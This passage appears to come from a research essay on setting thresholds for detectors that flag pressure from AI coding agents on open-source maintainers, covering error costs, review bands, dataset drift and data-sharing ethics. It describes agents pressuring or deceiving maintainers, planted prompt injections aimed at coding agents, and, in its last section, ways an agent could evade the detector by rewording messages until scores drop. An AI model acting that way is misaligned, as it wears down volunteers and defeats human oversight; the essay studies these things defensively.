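Prevalence matters as much as the costs do. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) note that the best classifier depends on prevalence and costs only through the ratio of two products, each being a class's prevalence multiplied by the cost of misclassifying it. If 20% of follow-ups were pressure, A would win whenever a miss cost more than about half as much as a false flag. A sustained campaign raises the prevalence of pressure, so a project facing one should lower its threshold even if it assigns the same costs to the two errors as before.

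### What a false positive costs

If maintainers never read the flagged follow-up, the cost has two parts:

C_FP = cost of the lost hearing + chance that the rejection was wrong × value of the contribution

A false positive denies the contributor a hearing even if the rejection was right, and it also loses the project a good contribution if the rejection was wrong. Suppose a lost hearing is as bad as losing one hour of volunteer work, 10% of the rejections were wrong, and a good contribution is worth 20 hours. On average, a false positive is then as bad as losing 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 3 hours of volunteer work.

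The 10% should be the share of false positives that contested a wrong rejection, which may be higher than the share of all rejections that were wrong. In the opening section's example of a crude detector that penalized insistence, 147 of the 490 false positives (30%) contested a wrong rejection. At that share, the expected loss from a false positive is 7 hours. Researchers can't calculate this without rejection labels.

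A lost hearing is hard to value because part of the harm is that the contributor may not come back. Legay and colleagues compared how often people submitted another pull request after an acceptance and after a rejection:

| | Kubernetes | Ansible | Rails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted again after an acceptance | 95.5% | 85.6% | 83.9% |
| Submitted again after a rejection | 88.2% | 73.0% | 69.2% |
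| Gap in percentage points | 7.3 | 12.6 | 14.7 |

The gap may overstate the effect of being rejected, because people who were going to leave anyway may also submit weaker work. Anyone who writes a follow-up has already been rejected, so the relevant number is how many more people leave because of the flag, which none of these studies measured.

Many newcomers submit pull requests but never have one accepted. Steinmacher and colleagues identified 10,099 such people in 21 projects, about 70% as many as those who had a pull request accepted. They estimated that around 30% felt demotivated or stopped contributing, but only 6.5% of the people invited to take the survey answered it, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to reply.

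Newcomers' prospects have since worsened. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Good First Issue Practices and Newcomer Pull Requests* (Hoshikawa and Tanaka, 2026) covers 37 popular projects, 30 of which label some issues as suitable for newcomers, and 1,117 pull requests that newcomers submitted for those issues. The share merged fell from 61.9% to 42.2% over the four years to June 2025, while newcomers' interest in such issues held steady.

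Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) conducted the largest study of the recent surge in AI contributions, *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*. They fitted a statistical model to the weekly activity of 294 repositories in 2023 and 2024, projected it into 2025, and compared the projection with what happened. The repositories received 6.8% more pull requests than projected, or about 520 extra a week. The merge rate was 18.18% below the projection (a drop of about nine percentage points) for people who submitted only once to a repository, and 3.45% below it for repeat contributors.

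The study can't show how many of the rejected pull requests were any good, so some of the drop may not be lost contributions. One-time contributors may have submitted worse code with AI, which would be a reason to filter more, or maintainers may have become quicker to turn strangers away, which would be a reason to filter less. Afroz and colleagues also couldn't see who had used AI, and they acknowledge that other changes in 2025 may have contributed to the drop.

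### What a miss costs

When a detector misses pressure, the maintainer has to deal with it:

C_FN = time spent + stress + added chance that she leaves × cost of losing her

If the pressure works and gets bad code merged, that harm belongs here too.

Surveys show that maintainers are short of time and often close to leaving. Sonar's *Maintainer burnout is real* reports that 22% of surveyed maintainers had quit a project and another 36% had considered it. Of these, 54% said other things in life or work took priority, 51% had lost interest, and 44% cited burnout. Some also said they were overwhelmed by users' demands. The survey predates the surge in coding agents, since Grams, who wrote the original post, dates it to late 2022.

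*Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (Carter, 2026) reports, from a more recent Linux Foundation survey in October 2026, that burnout has overtaken code quality as the main concern in projects with more than 50 contributors. In these projects, 64% of maintainers said that AI-assisted contributions had made reviews take longer, and they judged 31% of incoming pull requests to be low-quality AI work. Similarly, Rahman and colleagues found that 77.8% of their respondents had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common, and 25.9% called low-effort AI submissions by newcomers a major problem.

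These figures mostly measure the volume of work, and a maintainer can be overwhelmed by pull requests without anyone arguing with her. *Burnout in Open Source* is more directly about pressure. Heath, a psychologist, interviewed developers, read dozens of academic articles and analyzed 50 pieces by people in open source. Entitled and insulting messages came up repeatedly as a cause of burnout, which Heath calls a huge predictor of quitting. Whole teams sometimes withdraw, and Afroz and colleagues quote a mentor who reported that several groups within the Python community were taking the year off because of burnout.

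None of this shows how much a single pressure campaign raises the chance that a maintainer leaves, and the choice between A and B can depend on that increase. Suppose the time and stress come to 3 hours, the project would lose 1,000 hours if the maintainer left, and a false positive takes 3 hours.

| Added chance that she leaves | Cost of a miss | Ratio to a false positive | Better point |
|---|---|---|---|
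| 0.1% | 4 hours | 1.3 | B |
| 1.2% | 15 hours | 5 | B |
| 2% | 23 hours | 7.7 | A |

The answer changes at about 1.7% if a false positive takes up 3 hours, and at about 4.3% if it takes up 7. Nobody currently knows whether the true value is above or below either figure.

### Different actions need different thresholds

So far, we have assumed that a flag hides the follow-up from the maintainers. Some other actions do less harm when the detector is wrong, and others do more. The next table gives invented figures for the hours lost to each type of error. For hiding, it reuses the 3 and 15 hours from the middle row above.

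| Action | Harm if the follow-up is legitimate | Harm prevented if it is pressure | Beats doing nothing above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the maintainer privately | 0.1 | 3 | 3% |
| Have another person read it first | 1 | 13 | 7% |
| Hide it | 3 | 15 | 17% |
| Block the account | 30 | 20 | 60% |

Each threshold is the harm an action does to a legitimate follow-up, divided by the sum of that harm and the harm the action prevents when the message is pressure. Blocking prevents the most harm because it also stops later messages, but it requires the most certainty because wrongly blocking a contributor also prevents all their future contributions.

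A private warning can still do some harm, because a maintainer who expects manipulation may read a fair question less generously. Suspected AI use already has a similar effect. One of Rahman and colleagues' respondents had stopped writing long educational comments on pull requests that looked like unedited AI output. A newcomer whose stiff writing is mistaken for AI output could lose that help without learning why.

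When several actions are available, beating "do nothing" isn't enough. The project should choose the action with the lowest expected cost at each probability, which gives different cutoffs:

| Probability of pressure | Cheapest action |
|---|---|
| Below 3% | Do nothing |
| 3% to 8% | Warn the maintainer |
| 8% to 50% | Have another person read it |
| 50% to 84% | Hide it |
| Above 84% | Block the account |

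When the only alternative is to do nothing, hiding a follow-up is worthwhile once the probability that it is agent pressure reaches 17%. The threshold for hiding it unread rises to 50% if somebody else can read it first. A project without such a reader will therefore hide more legitimate follow-ups, even if it cares about contributors just as much.

### A band for human review

A project can use two thresholds. It takes no action on follow-ups that score below the lower one, acts automatically on those above the higher one, and sends the rest to a person. With A as the lower threshold and B as the higher, the project would automatically hide the 198 follow-ups flagged at B and have someone read the other 452 flagged at A.

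If the reader makes no mistakes, the remaining errors are the 98 legitimate follow-ups that the project hid automatically and the 40 cases of pressure below the lower threshold. If a miss costs five units and a false positive costs one, these errors cost 298 units, plus the time to read 452 follow-ups. B alone costs 598 units, so adding the reader is better as long as reading one follow-up costs less than about two-thirds as much as a false positive.

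Nearly half of the 198 automatically hidden follow-ups are legitimate. If having a person read a follow-up is less than about half as bad as a false positive, a person should read all 650 and none should be hidden automatically. A review band is useful only if the detector is quite accurate at its highest scores, or if the project has too few readers.

Projects will probably have few people available to read submissions. When Afroz and colleagues asked 229 open-source practitioners which measures they were likely to adopt, 71% chose closing submissions unread if they had obvious red flags, and 58% chose marking risky ones for closer scrutiny. Only 34% chose rotating the work of sorting submissions or sharing it with the community. The researchers think projects prefer measures that require little effort.

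One solution is to decide how many follow-ups people can read and set the lower threshold to match. Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, tested this approach on a related problem, predicting which of 33,707 pull requests by agents would need the most reviewing. If maintainers looked only at the 20% with the highest predicted effort, they would see 69% of the pull requests that needed the most reviewing, against about 20% if they picked the same number at random. Pressure may be harder to predict, because the model relied heavily on the size of the change and a threat can be one line long.

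Dao and colleagues also worry that their filter would be unfair to large changes that a project needs, and they suggest exceptions for pull requests linked to a known issue. A pressure detector could have a similar exception, where a person always reads a follow-up that contains a new test or crash log. Agents would soon learn to attach one, but a person would still read any threat that came with it.

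### Capping one error rate instead

A project can set a threshold without estimating how much harm each error does. It fixes a limit on one error and minimizes the other, which statisticians call the Neyman–Pearson approach. For example, it could flag no more than 1% of legitimate follow-ups and, within that limit, catch as much pressure as it can. This limit would rule out A and allow B.

A cap on how often the detector wrongly flags legitimate contributors is easy to explain, and outsiders can check whether it is met. It also protects individual contributors, because the limit holds however much maintainers would gain from exceeding it. Minimizing the total harm from both errors would allow a small relief for many maintainers to outweigh a serious loss for one contributor.

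However, a cap still implies a judgment about how bad a miss is compared with a false flag, and that judgment changes with prevalence. At 2% prevalence, choosing B over A makes sense only if a miss is no worse than about 6.5 false flags. At 20%, keeping the same cap means missing 600 more cases of pressure to avoid 320 false flags, which few maintainers would accept during a campaign against them. At 0.2%, B still meets the cap but produces about 10 false flags for every correct one.

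An overall cap can also hide who bears the errors, as the overall rate did in the opening section's example. Separate caps for people who contest a wrong rejection and for newcomers would be better, if the dataset contains enough of each group to measure its error rate.

The project can combine the two approaches by capping the false positive rate and then choosing, among the thresholds at or below the cap, the one that does the least total harm. With a cap of 3%, it couldn't use A even if a miss did ten times as much harm as a false flag.

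### Who should set the costs?

Maintainers have a strong claim to decide how to weigh the two errors, because they do the work, usually unpaid, and they alone live with the stress of a missed campaign. Projects also differ in what they can tolerate. Yang and colleagues found that projects under similar pressure from AI contributions respond very differently. Some prohibit them, some allow them if a person takes responsibility, and others enforce their existing quality standards. An interviewee from an education-oriented project told Afroz and colleagues that the project was extremely lenient about AI use because of its purpose. A single ratio for all of GitHub would suit few of these projects.

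The objection is that most of the harm from a false positive falls on people other than the maintainers. The contributor doesn't get a hearing, and users are left with the bug. The project is harmed too, but later, and its maintainers don't notice. Afroz and colleagues warn of "defensive closure", in which a project protects its reviewers by limiting the ways people can contribute, and looks stable for years while it runs out of future maintainers. Contributors who leave after a false flag rarely explain why, so maintainers will notice missed cases of pressure much more clearly than the loss of these contributors.

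Maintainers may not always set the threshold too low. Heath describes developers who feel guilty about leaving any request unanswered, and such a developer might understate how much pressure harms her. Contributors, unlike maintainers who want quiet, would gain from a high threshold and wouldn't have to read what got through. The hosting platform could consider both sides, but it isn't neutral either, because it benefits from activity.

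A reasonable compromise is to let the action determine who sets the threshold. Maintainers should set their own thresholds for receiving a private warning or asking a colleague to read something first, because these mostly affect their own time. Hiding and blocking affect other people, so for these a project should publish the relative weight it gives to the two errors, accept a cap on false positives that contributors helped to set, and let someone who wasn't involved in the dispute hear appeals. This gives contributors some protection while letting maintainers decide how much abuse they read.

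### When nobody can state the costs exactly

Most people can't say whether a miss is 4 or 6 times as bad as a false flag, but they often don't need to. *Cost Curves* (2006) quotes the argument that it is enough to know whether the true ratio is above or below the crossing point. Here the crossing point is about 6.5, so a maintainer can ask herself whether she would let seven fair questions go unanswered to avoid one campaign of pressure. If she would clearly accept twenty, A is better.

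When people disagree or can't answer, researchers can calculate the total cost for a range of ratios:

| Cost of a miss, in false flags | Point A | Point B | No detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 530 | 198 | 200 |
| 2 | 570 | 298 | 400 |
| 5 | 690 | 598 | 1,000 |
| 8 | 810 | 898 | 1,600 |
| 20 | 1,290 | 2,098 | 4,000 |

If everyone agrees that the ratio is between 2 and 8, B is the safer choice. At worst it costs 88 units more than A, while A could cost 272 more than B. If the ratio could be as high as 20, A is safer, because B could then cost 808 units more than A. At a ratio of 1, B is hardly better than no detector, even before counting the effort of running one.

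Plotting these totals against the ratio gives a simple cost curve. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) shows that one type of cost curve corresponds closely to the decision curves that medical researchers use for the same purpose. According to the same paper, the costs built into such charts may not suit a particular setting, so a project shouldn't copy a ratio from medicine.

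The other inputs need the same treatment. Flores and colleagues average the costs over a plausible range of prevalence instead of relying on one figure. In the example, the crossing point is about 13 at a prevalence of 1%, 6.5 at 2%, and 2.5 at 5%, so a modest error in prevalence can matter as much as a serious disagreement about costs. Errors in the estimated rates also move the crossing point. A small sample could easily fail to reveal that A actually misses 35% of the pressure. If it does, and B still misses 50%, the crossing point at 2% prevalence rises from 6.5 to about 13.

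Projects should also repeat the calculation when their circumstances change, as they did at curl, a widely used data transfer tool. AI-generated vulnerability reports overwhelmed the project in 2025, and it stopped paying for vulnerability reports in January 2026. By April, its lead developer said that the low-quality reports had stopped and that it was receiving more and more very good ones, almost all written with AI's help, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026). A filter that treated signs of AI use as suspicious might have saved the project a lot of time in 2025, but by April 2026 it would have hidden some of the best reports.

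## How long does such a dataset stay valid, and can it be shared?

The labels on an old thread can stay correct indefinitely, because annotators judge a rejection by the code and rules at the time. Error rates measured on those threads go out of date much sooner, because agents, project rules and the people allowed to contribute keep changing. Sharing the threads lets others check and update the rates, but it can also expose the people in them and show agents what a detector misses.

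### What changes from one year to the next

Raskin and colleagues found that 13 pull requests opened in September 2025 were marked as slop, compared with 335 opened in July 2026. Some of this rise may only reflect the word "slop" spreading among maintainers. But a dataset that ended in September 2025 would contain almost nothing from the period when most of these pull requests were opened.

New agents also write differently. In Qi and colleagues' data, one coding agent's descriptions were typically ten times as long as another's, so the typical follow-up could change noticeably when a different agent becomes popular.

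Project rules on AI contributions also change quickly. In the repositories that Yang and colleagues sampled for their study of AI policies, the median adoption date was November 2025 and the data ended in February 2026, so about half of the policies were at most four months old. A maintainer who closed a working patch only because an AI wrote it could have been wrong to do so in October but justified by a new policy in December.

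GitHub has given projects new ways to restrict outside contributions. Projects can turn pull requests off or accept them only from collaborators, the people with write access (GitHub, *New repository settings for configuring pull request access*, 2026). They can also cap how many pull requests an outsider can have open at once (GitHub, *Limit open pull requests for users without write access*, 2026), and an organization can apply one cap to all its projects (GitHub, *Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026). In *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*, Choinière (2026) reports choosing a cap of 20 for the mapping software GRASS, from a permitted range of 1 to 1,000.

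These controls affect some kinds of follow-up more than others. A cap on open pull requests stops an agent from opening thirty at once, but closed ones don't count toward it, so the agent can resubmit the same change each time a maintainer closes it. If a project accepts pull requests only from collaborators, outsiders can't resubmit, but they can still comment on existing threads. The dataset should record when each project adopted each control, or a researcher may mistake the effect of a new setting for an improvement in contributors' behavior.

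### What a random split hides

Researchers test a detector on threads left out of its training data. If they choose the test threads at random, threads from the same project, period or agent end up in both the training and test sets. Suppose one agent sends similar polite threats to forty projects, and a random split puts thirty of those threats in the training set. The detector may recognize the other ten by their phrasing and still miss threats from a different agent.

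*Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) measured this effect on a model that predicts which lines of code developers will remove first. The model's concordance, the share of pairs it ranks correctly (0.5 for guessing), was 0.83 when the researchers split the lines by file and 0.72 when they tested it on later data. Across five cutoff dates, concordance ranged from 0.55 to 0.72, so a single cutoff could have been badly misleading. The paper recommends using several cutoffs and reporting the spread.

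Unfamiliar projects cause a similar drop. In *JavaVulBench* (2026), a test of models that look for security flaws in Java code, one model's F1 score fell from 0.446 on a random split to 0.298 on projects absent from its training data. Another model's score fell to zero because it flagged no flaws at the default threshold. A pressure detector's threshold could fail the same way, so a project should check the threshold on its own follow-ups before relying on it.

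Random splits aren't always misleading. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) finds them adequate for typical datasets without a time order, and in its data on advertising clicks, keeping each advertisement's records together changed the score by only 0.01. But contested threads have both a time order and strong groupings, so researchers should test for both effects. The false negative rates might look like this, with invented numbers:

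| | Same period as the training data | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Projects in the training data | 15% | 22% |
| Other projects | 24% | 33% |

A random split would give an error rate close to 15%. When the detector is used next year, the rate should be about 22% for projects that contributed training threads and about 33% for projects that contributed none.

To keep later information out of the training data, all threads from one campaign should be on the same side of the split, even if they come from different projects, and the training labels should be the ones that existed at the cutoff date. A detector trained on the revised labels for the xz messages would use information that nobody had in 2022.

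A detector built on a language model may have been trained on the test threads. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that later models can train on any test material once it is public, and that a company may have had private access to some of it earlier. The remedy is to keep collecting new threads and to test each model only on threads posted after its training cutoff.

New labels are also the only way to notice that a detector is getting worse. With 400 newly labeled legitimate follow-ups every quarter, researchers could measure a false positive rate of 5% to within about two percentage points. Measuring the false negative rate takes far more reading. Researchers may have to combine several quarters to find enough cases of pressure, which would make a decline in the detector's performance harder to see.

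High overall accuracy on newer data isn't enough to show that a labeling tool still works as well as it did in testing. Rahman, Imran and Damevski worried that their 898 training conversations were older than the 2024 conversations they wanted to label. Their validator, the program that picks labels for people to review, passed a test on a separate dataset, and the final labels were 99.90% accurate. But only 9% of the labels it picked were wrong, compared with 68% in the original test, so reviewers spent most of their time on correct labels.

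### When two projects dominate

About 42% of the pull requests in Raskin and colleagues' dataset come from transformers (454) and click (291), while the median project supplied 4.5. These two projects raise the share of unexplained cases from a tenth to a quarter, and the lower figure is a better guide to other projects. Every case in which a bot acted on the author's profile came from transformers.

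A detector's error rates can be distorted in the same way. Suppose 420 of 1,000 legitimate follow-ups come from two projects, and the detector flags 2% of those and 8% of the other 580. The combined false positive rate is 5.5%, which is too high for the two projects and too low for the others. Researchers should recalculate each rate with each large project left out in turn. They can also limit how many threads they label per project and use sampling weights when they need the overall rate.

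### Threads that disappear

Only seven of the 1,786 pull requests (0.4%) disappeared before Raskin and colleagues could annotate them, but nobody knows how many had disappeared before the researchers first searched. The losses are also unlikely to be random, because people delete what embarrasses them and platforms remove accounts that break the rules.

Since July 2026, projects have had an easier way to hide threads. GitHub's *Repository admins can archive pull requests* (2026) describes a tool for archiving spammy or abusive pull requests. Only the repository's administrators can see an archived pull request, and everyone else gets a "not found" error. Turning off pull requests also hides all of a project's existing ones. Archiving is still better for research than deletion, because a cooperative administrator can find the archived threads and share them.

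Missing threads can bias the false negative rate in either direction. Suppose a detector misses 40 of 200 cases of pressure, or 20%, and 60 of the 200 later disappear. If those 60 were mostly crude threats and the detector had caught 54, it misses 34 of the remaining 140, or 24%. If they were mostly careful deceptions and it had caught only 30, it misses 10 of the remaining 140, or 7%. Projects probably remove crude abuse quickly, while the deception in the AI Security Institute's test disappeared after an investigation, so one dataset could lose both kinds of case.

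The best protection is to save threads as they happen. Nobody can tell which rejections will lead to a dispute, so researchers should choose projects beforehand and copy every thread in which a maintainer closes a pull request. They should copy each thread again at short intervals, keeping every version of an edited comment and recording when it was copied.

Even frequent copying will miss comments that their authors delete within minutes, as well as private messages and acts on other sites. It also preserves things that people were arguably right to take back, such as an insult that its author deleted the next morning.

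Archives need a way to remove material. *Public Git Archive* (2018), a large collection of code histories, accepts requests to remove repositories. If a dataset of disputes does the same, the people who behaved worst may be the most likely to ask for removal. One compromise is to delete the person's name and text but keep the labels and existing detector scores. Published error rates then remain correct, although nobody can test a new detector on that thread.

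### The people in the data

A contributor could lose a job if a dataset publicly labels them as manipulative. A maintainer may face renewed demands, or ridicule for an unpaid decision, if experts called their rejection of a contribution wrong. Raskin and colleagues acknowledge that even their "slop" label characterizes identifiable authors in a lasting way, and they report behavior in aggregate where possible.

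Some of the labels will also be false. In the earlier example, annotators mislabeled only 1% of legitimate follow-ups, but publishing the names would have falsely accused the people who wrote roughly a third of the messages labeled as pressure.

Removing names isn't enough if the words stay searchable. In *Disguising Reddit sources and the efficacy of ethical research*, Reagle (2022) tried to find the original posts behind 22 research reports. He found sources for all three reports that quoted word for word, and for 11 of the 19 that claimed to reword. One report had added a single adjective to a twenty-word phrase. Another had tested its rewording with searches, and Reagle found none of its eight sources.

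AI has made identification cheaper. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) summarized the posts of 338 Hacker News users who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, removed direct identifiers from the summaries, and asked an AI agent to identify the users. It correctly identified 67% of them, and 90% of its guesses were right, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person. People who link to their own profiles are probably easier to identify than most, and a single dispute contains less information than years of posts. But a disputed thread also contains a patch, and anyone who searches for the code may find the original thread.

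### What the terms and ethics guidance allow

GitHub's acceptable use policies let researchers use "public, non-personal information" if any resulting publications are open access. Archivists may use public information for archival purposes. Anyone who collects personal information must secure it and respond promptly to removal requests. *Teaching Mining Software Repositories* (2025) suggests working with non-personal data. That is practical for a study of acceptance rates but harder for a dataset of disputes, because what somebody wrote in a quarrel is difficult to call non-personal even without a name. Researchers should therefore ask an ethics board before they collect anything, even if it is public.

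The same guidance recommends consulting everyone affected by the research and weighing its benefits against possible harm. Consent would be the clearest safeguard. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of conversations with coding agents, includes only developers who had opted in to recording and published their logs. But someone running a pressure campaign has little reason to opt in, so a dataset that required everyone's consent would lose many of the cases it is meant to cover. *Should I Get Involved?* (2022) also raises the question of how a whole community could consent before anyone studies it. Even if maintainers agree on behalf of their project, they can hardly do so for the contributors they rejected.

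### Four ways to release the threads

| Option | What others can reproduce | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Links and labels only | Results on threads that are still online and unedited | Each label leads straight to the person it describes |
| Paraphrased threads | The reasoning behind the labels, but not a detector's error rates | The detector would be scoring somebody else's wording |
| Controlled access to the full text | Everything, for approved researchers | Somebody has to pay for it and decide who gets in |
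| Private test set | Error rates for any detector that its developer submits | Outsiders can't check the labels |

Publishing only links may be the worst choice for privacy in this dataset, since anyone can follow a link from the label "pressure" to a username, although links do avoid copying people's words and respect later deletions. Paraphrasing suits examples in a paper, and *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) paraphrases every Reddit post that it uses as an example. In a test set, however, paraphrasing could make even a carefully worded threat look blunt, and using a language model to do it would make every contributor sound like an AI.

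A fifth option is to publish the original text without usernames. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) does this for hidden instructions that people planted on GitHub to manipulate AI agents, because developers need real attacks to test their systems against. That reason is weaker here because the published text would be a person's side of a dispute.

Sharing works best when only part of the dataset is public. Researchers can publish the codebook, their code, the simulated threads and totals that don't identify anyone. They can give other approved researchers access to the real threads under an agreement not to identify anyone, and keep the most recent threads private for testing.

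### Could publication teach agents to avoid the detector?

An agent that has read the codebook could add one trivial new fact to every message, so that none counts as empty repetition. It could also phrase a threat as concern for the maintainer's reputation. An agent that can run the detector doesn't need the codebook, because it can rewrite each message until the score falls below the threshold.

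Secrecy has a serious drawback, though. Contributors can't appeal a flag without knowing which rule their message broke, and outsiders can't object that a rule is unfair to newcomers or people writing in a second language. The researchers' mistakes would also stay hidden.

An agent that knows the rules can avoid a flag by bringing real evidence, waiting a week between reminders and accepting a final answer, all of which make it a tolerable contributor. Evasion does damage when an agent follows the wording of a rule and still wears the maintainer down. So there is a good case for publishing the rules of conduct while keeping the test threads and the detector's exact scores private.

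To estimate how much publishing the codebook would help agents evade detection, researchers can give it to half of the agents in a simulation. If a detector misses 25% of the pressure from agents without the codebook and 40% from agents with it, the rules probably need rewriting before they are published, because agents have found ways to follow them and still apply pressure.

A private test set also leaks slowly, since a developer who submits a hundred versions of a detector can learn from the scores which changes help. The organization that runs the test should limit submissions, replace the threads regularly, perhaps every year, and move the old ones to controlled access. Reviewers chosen by both maintainers and contributors should be able to check a random sample of the private labels. A project that hides someone's message should tell them which rule the message broke and which sentence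 broke it, even if the test set stays secret.
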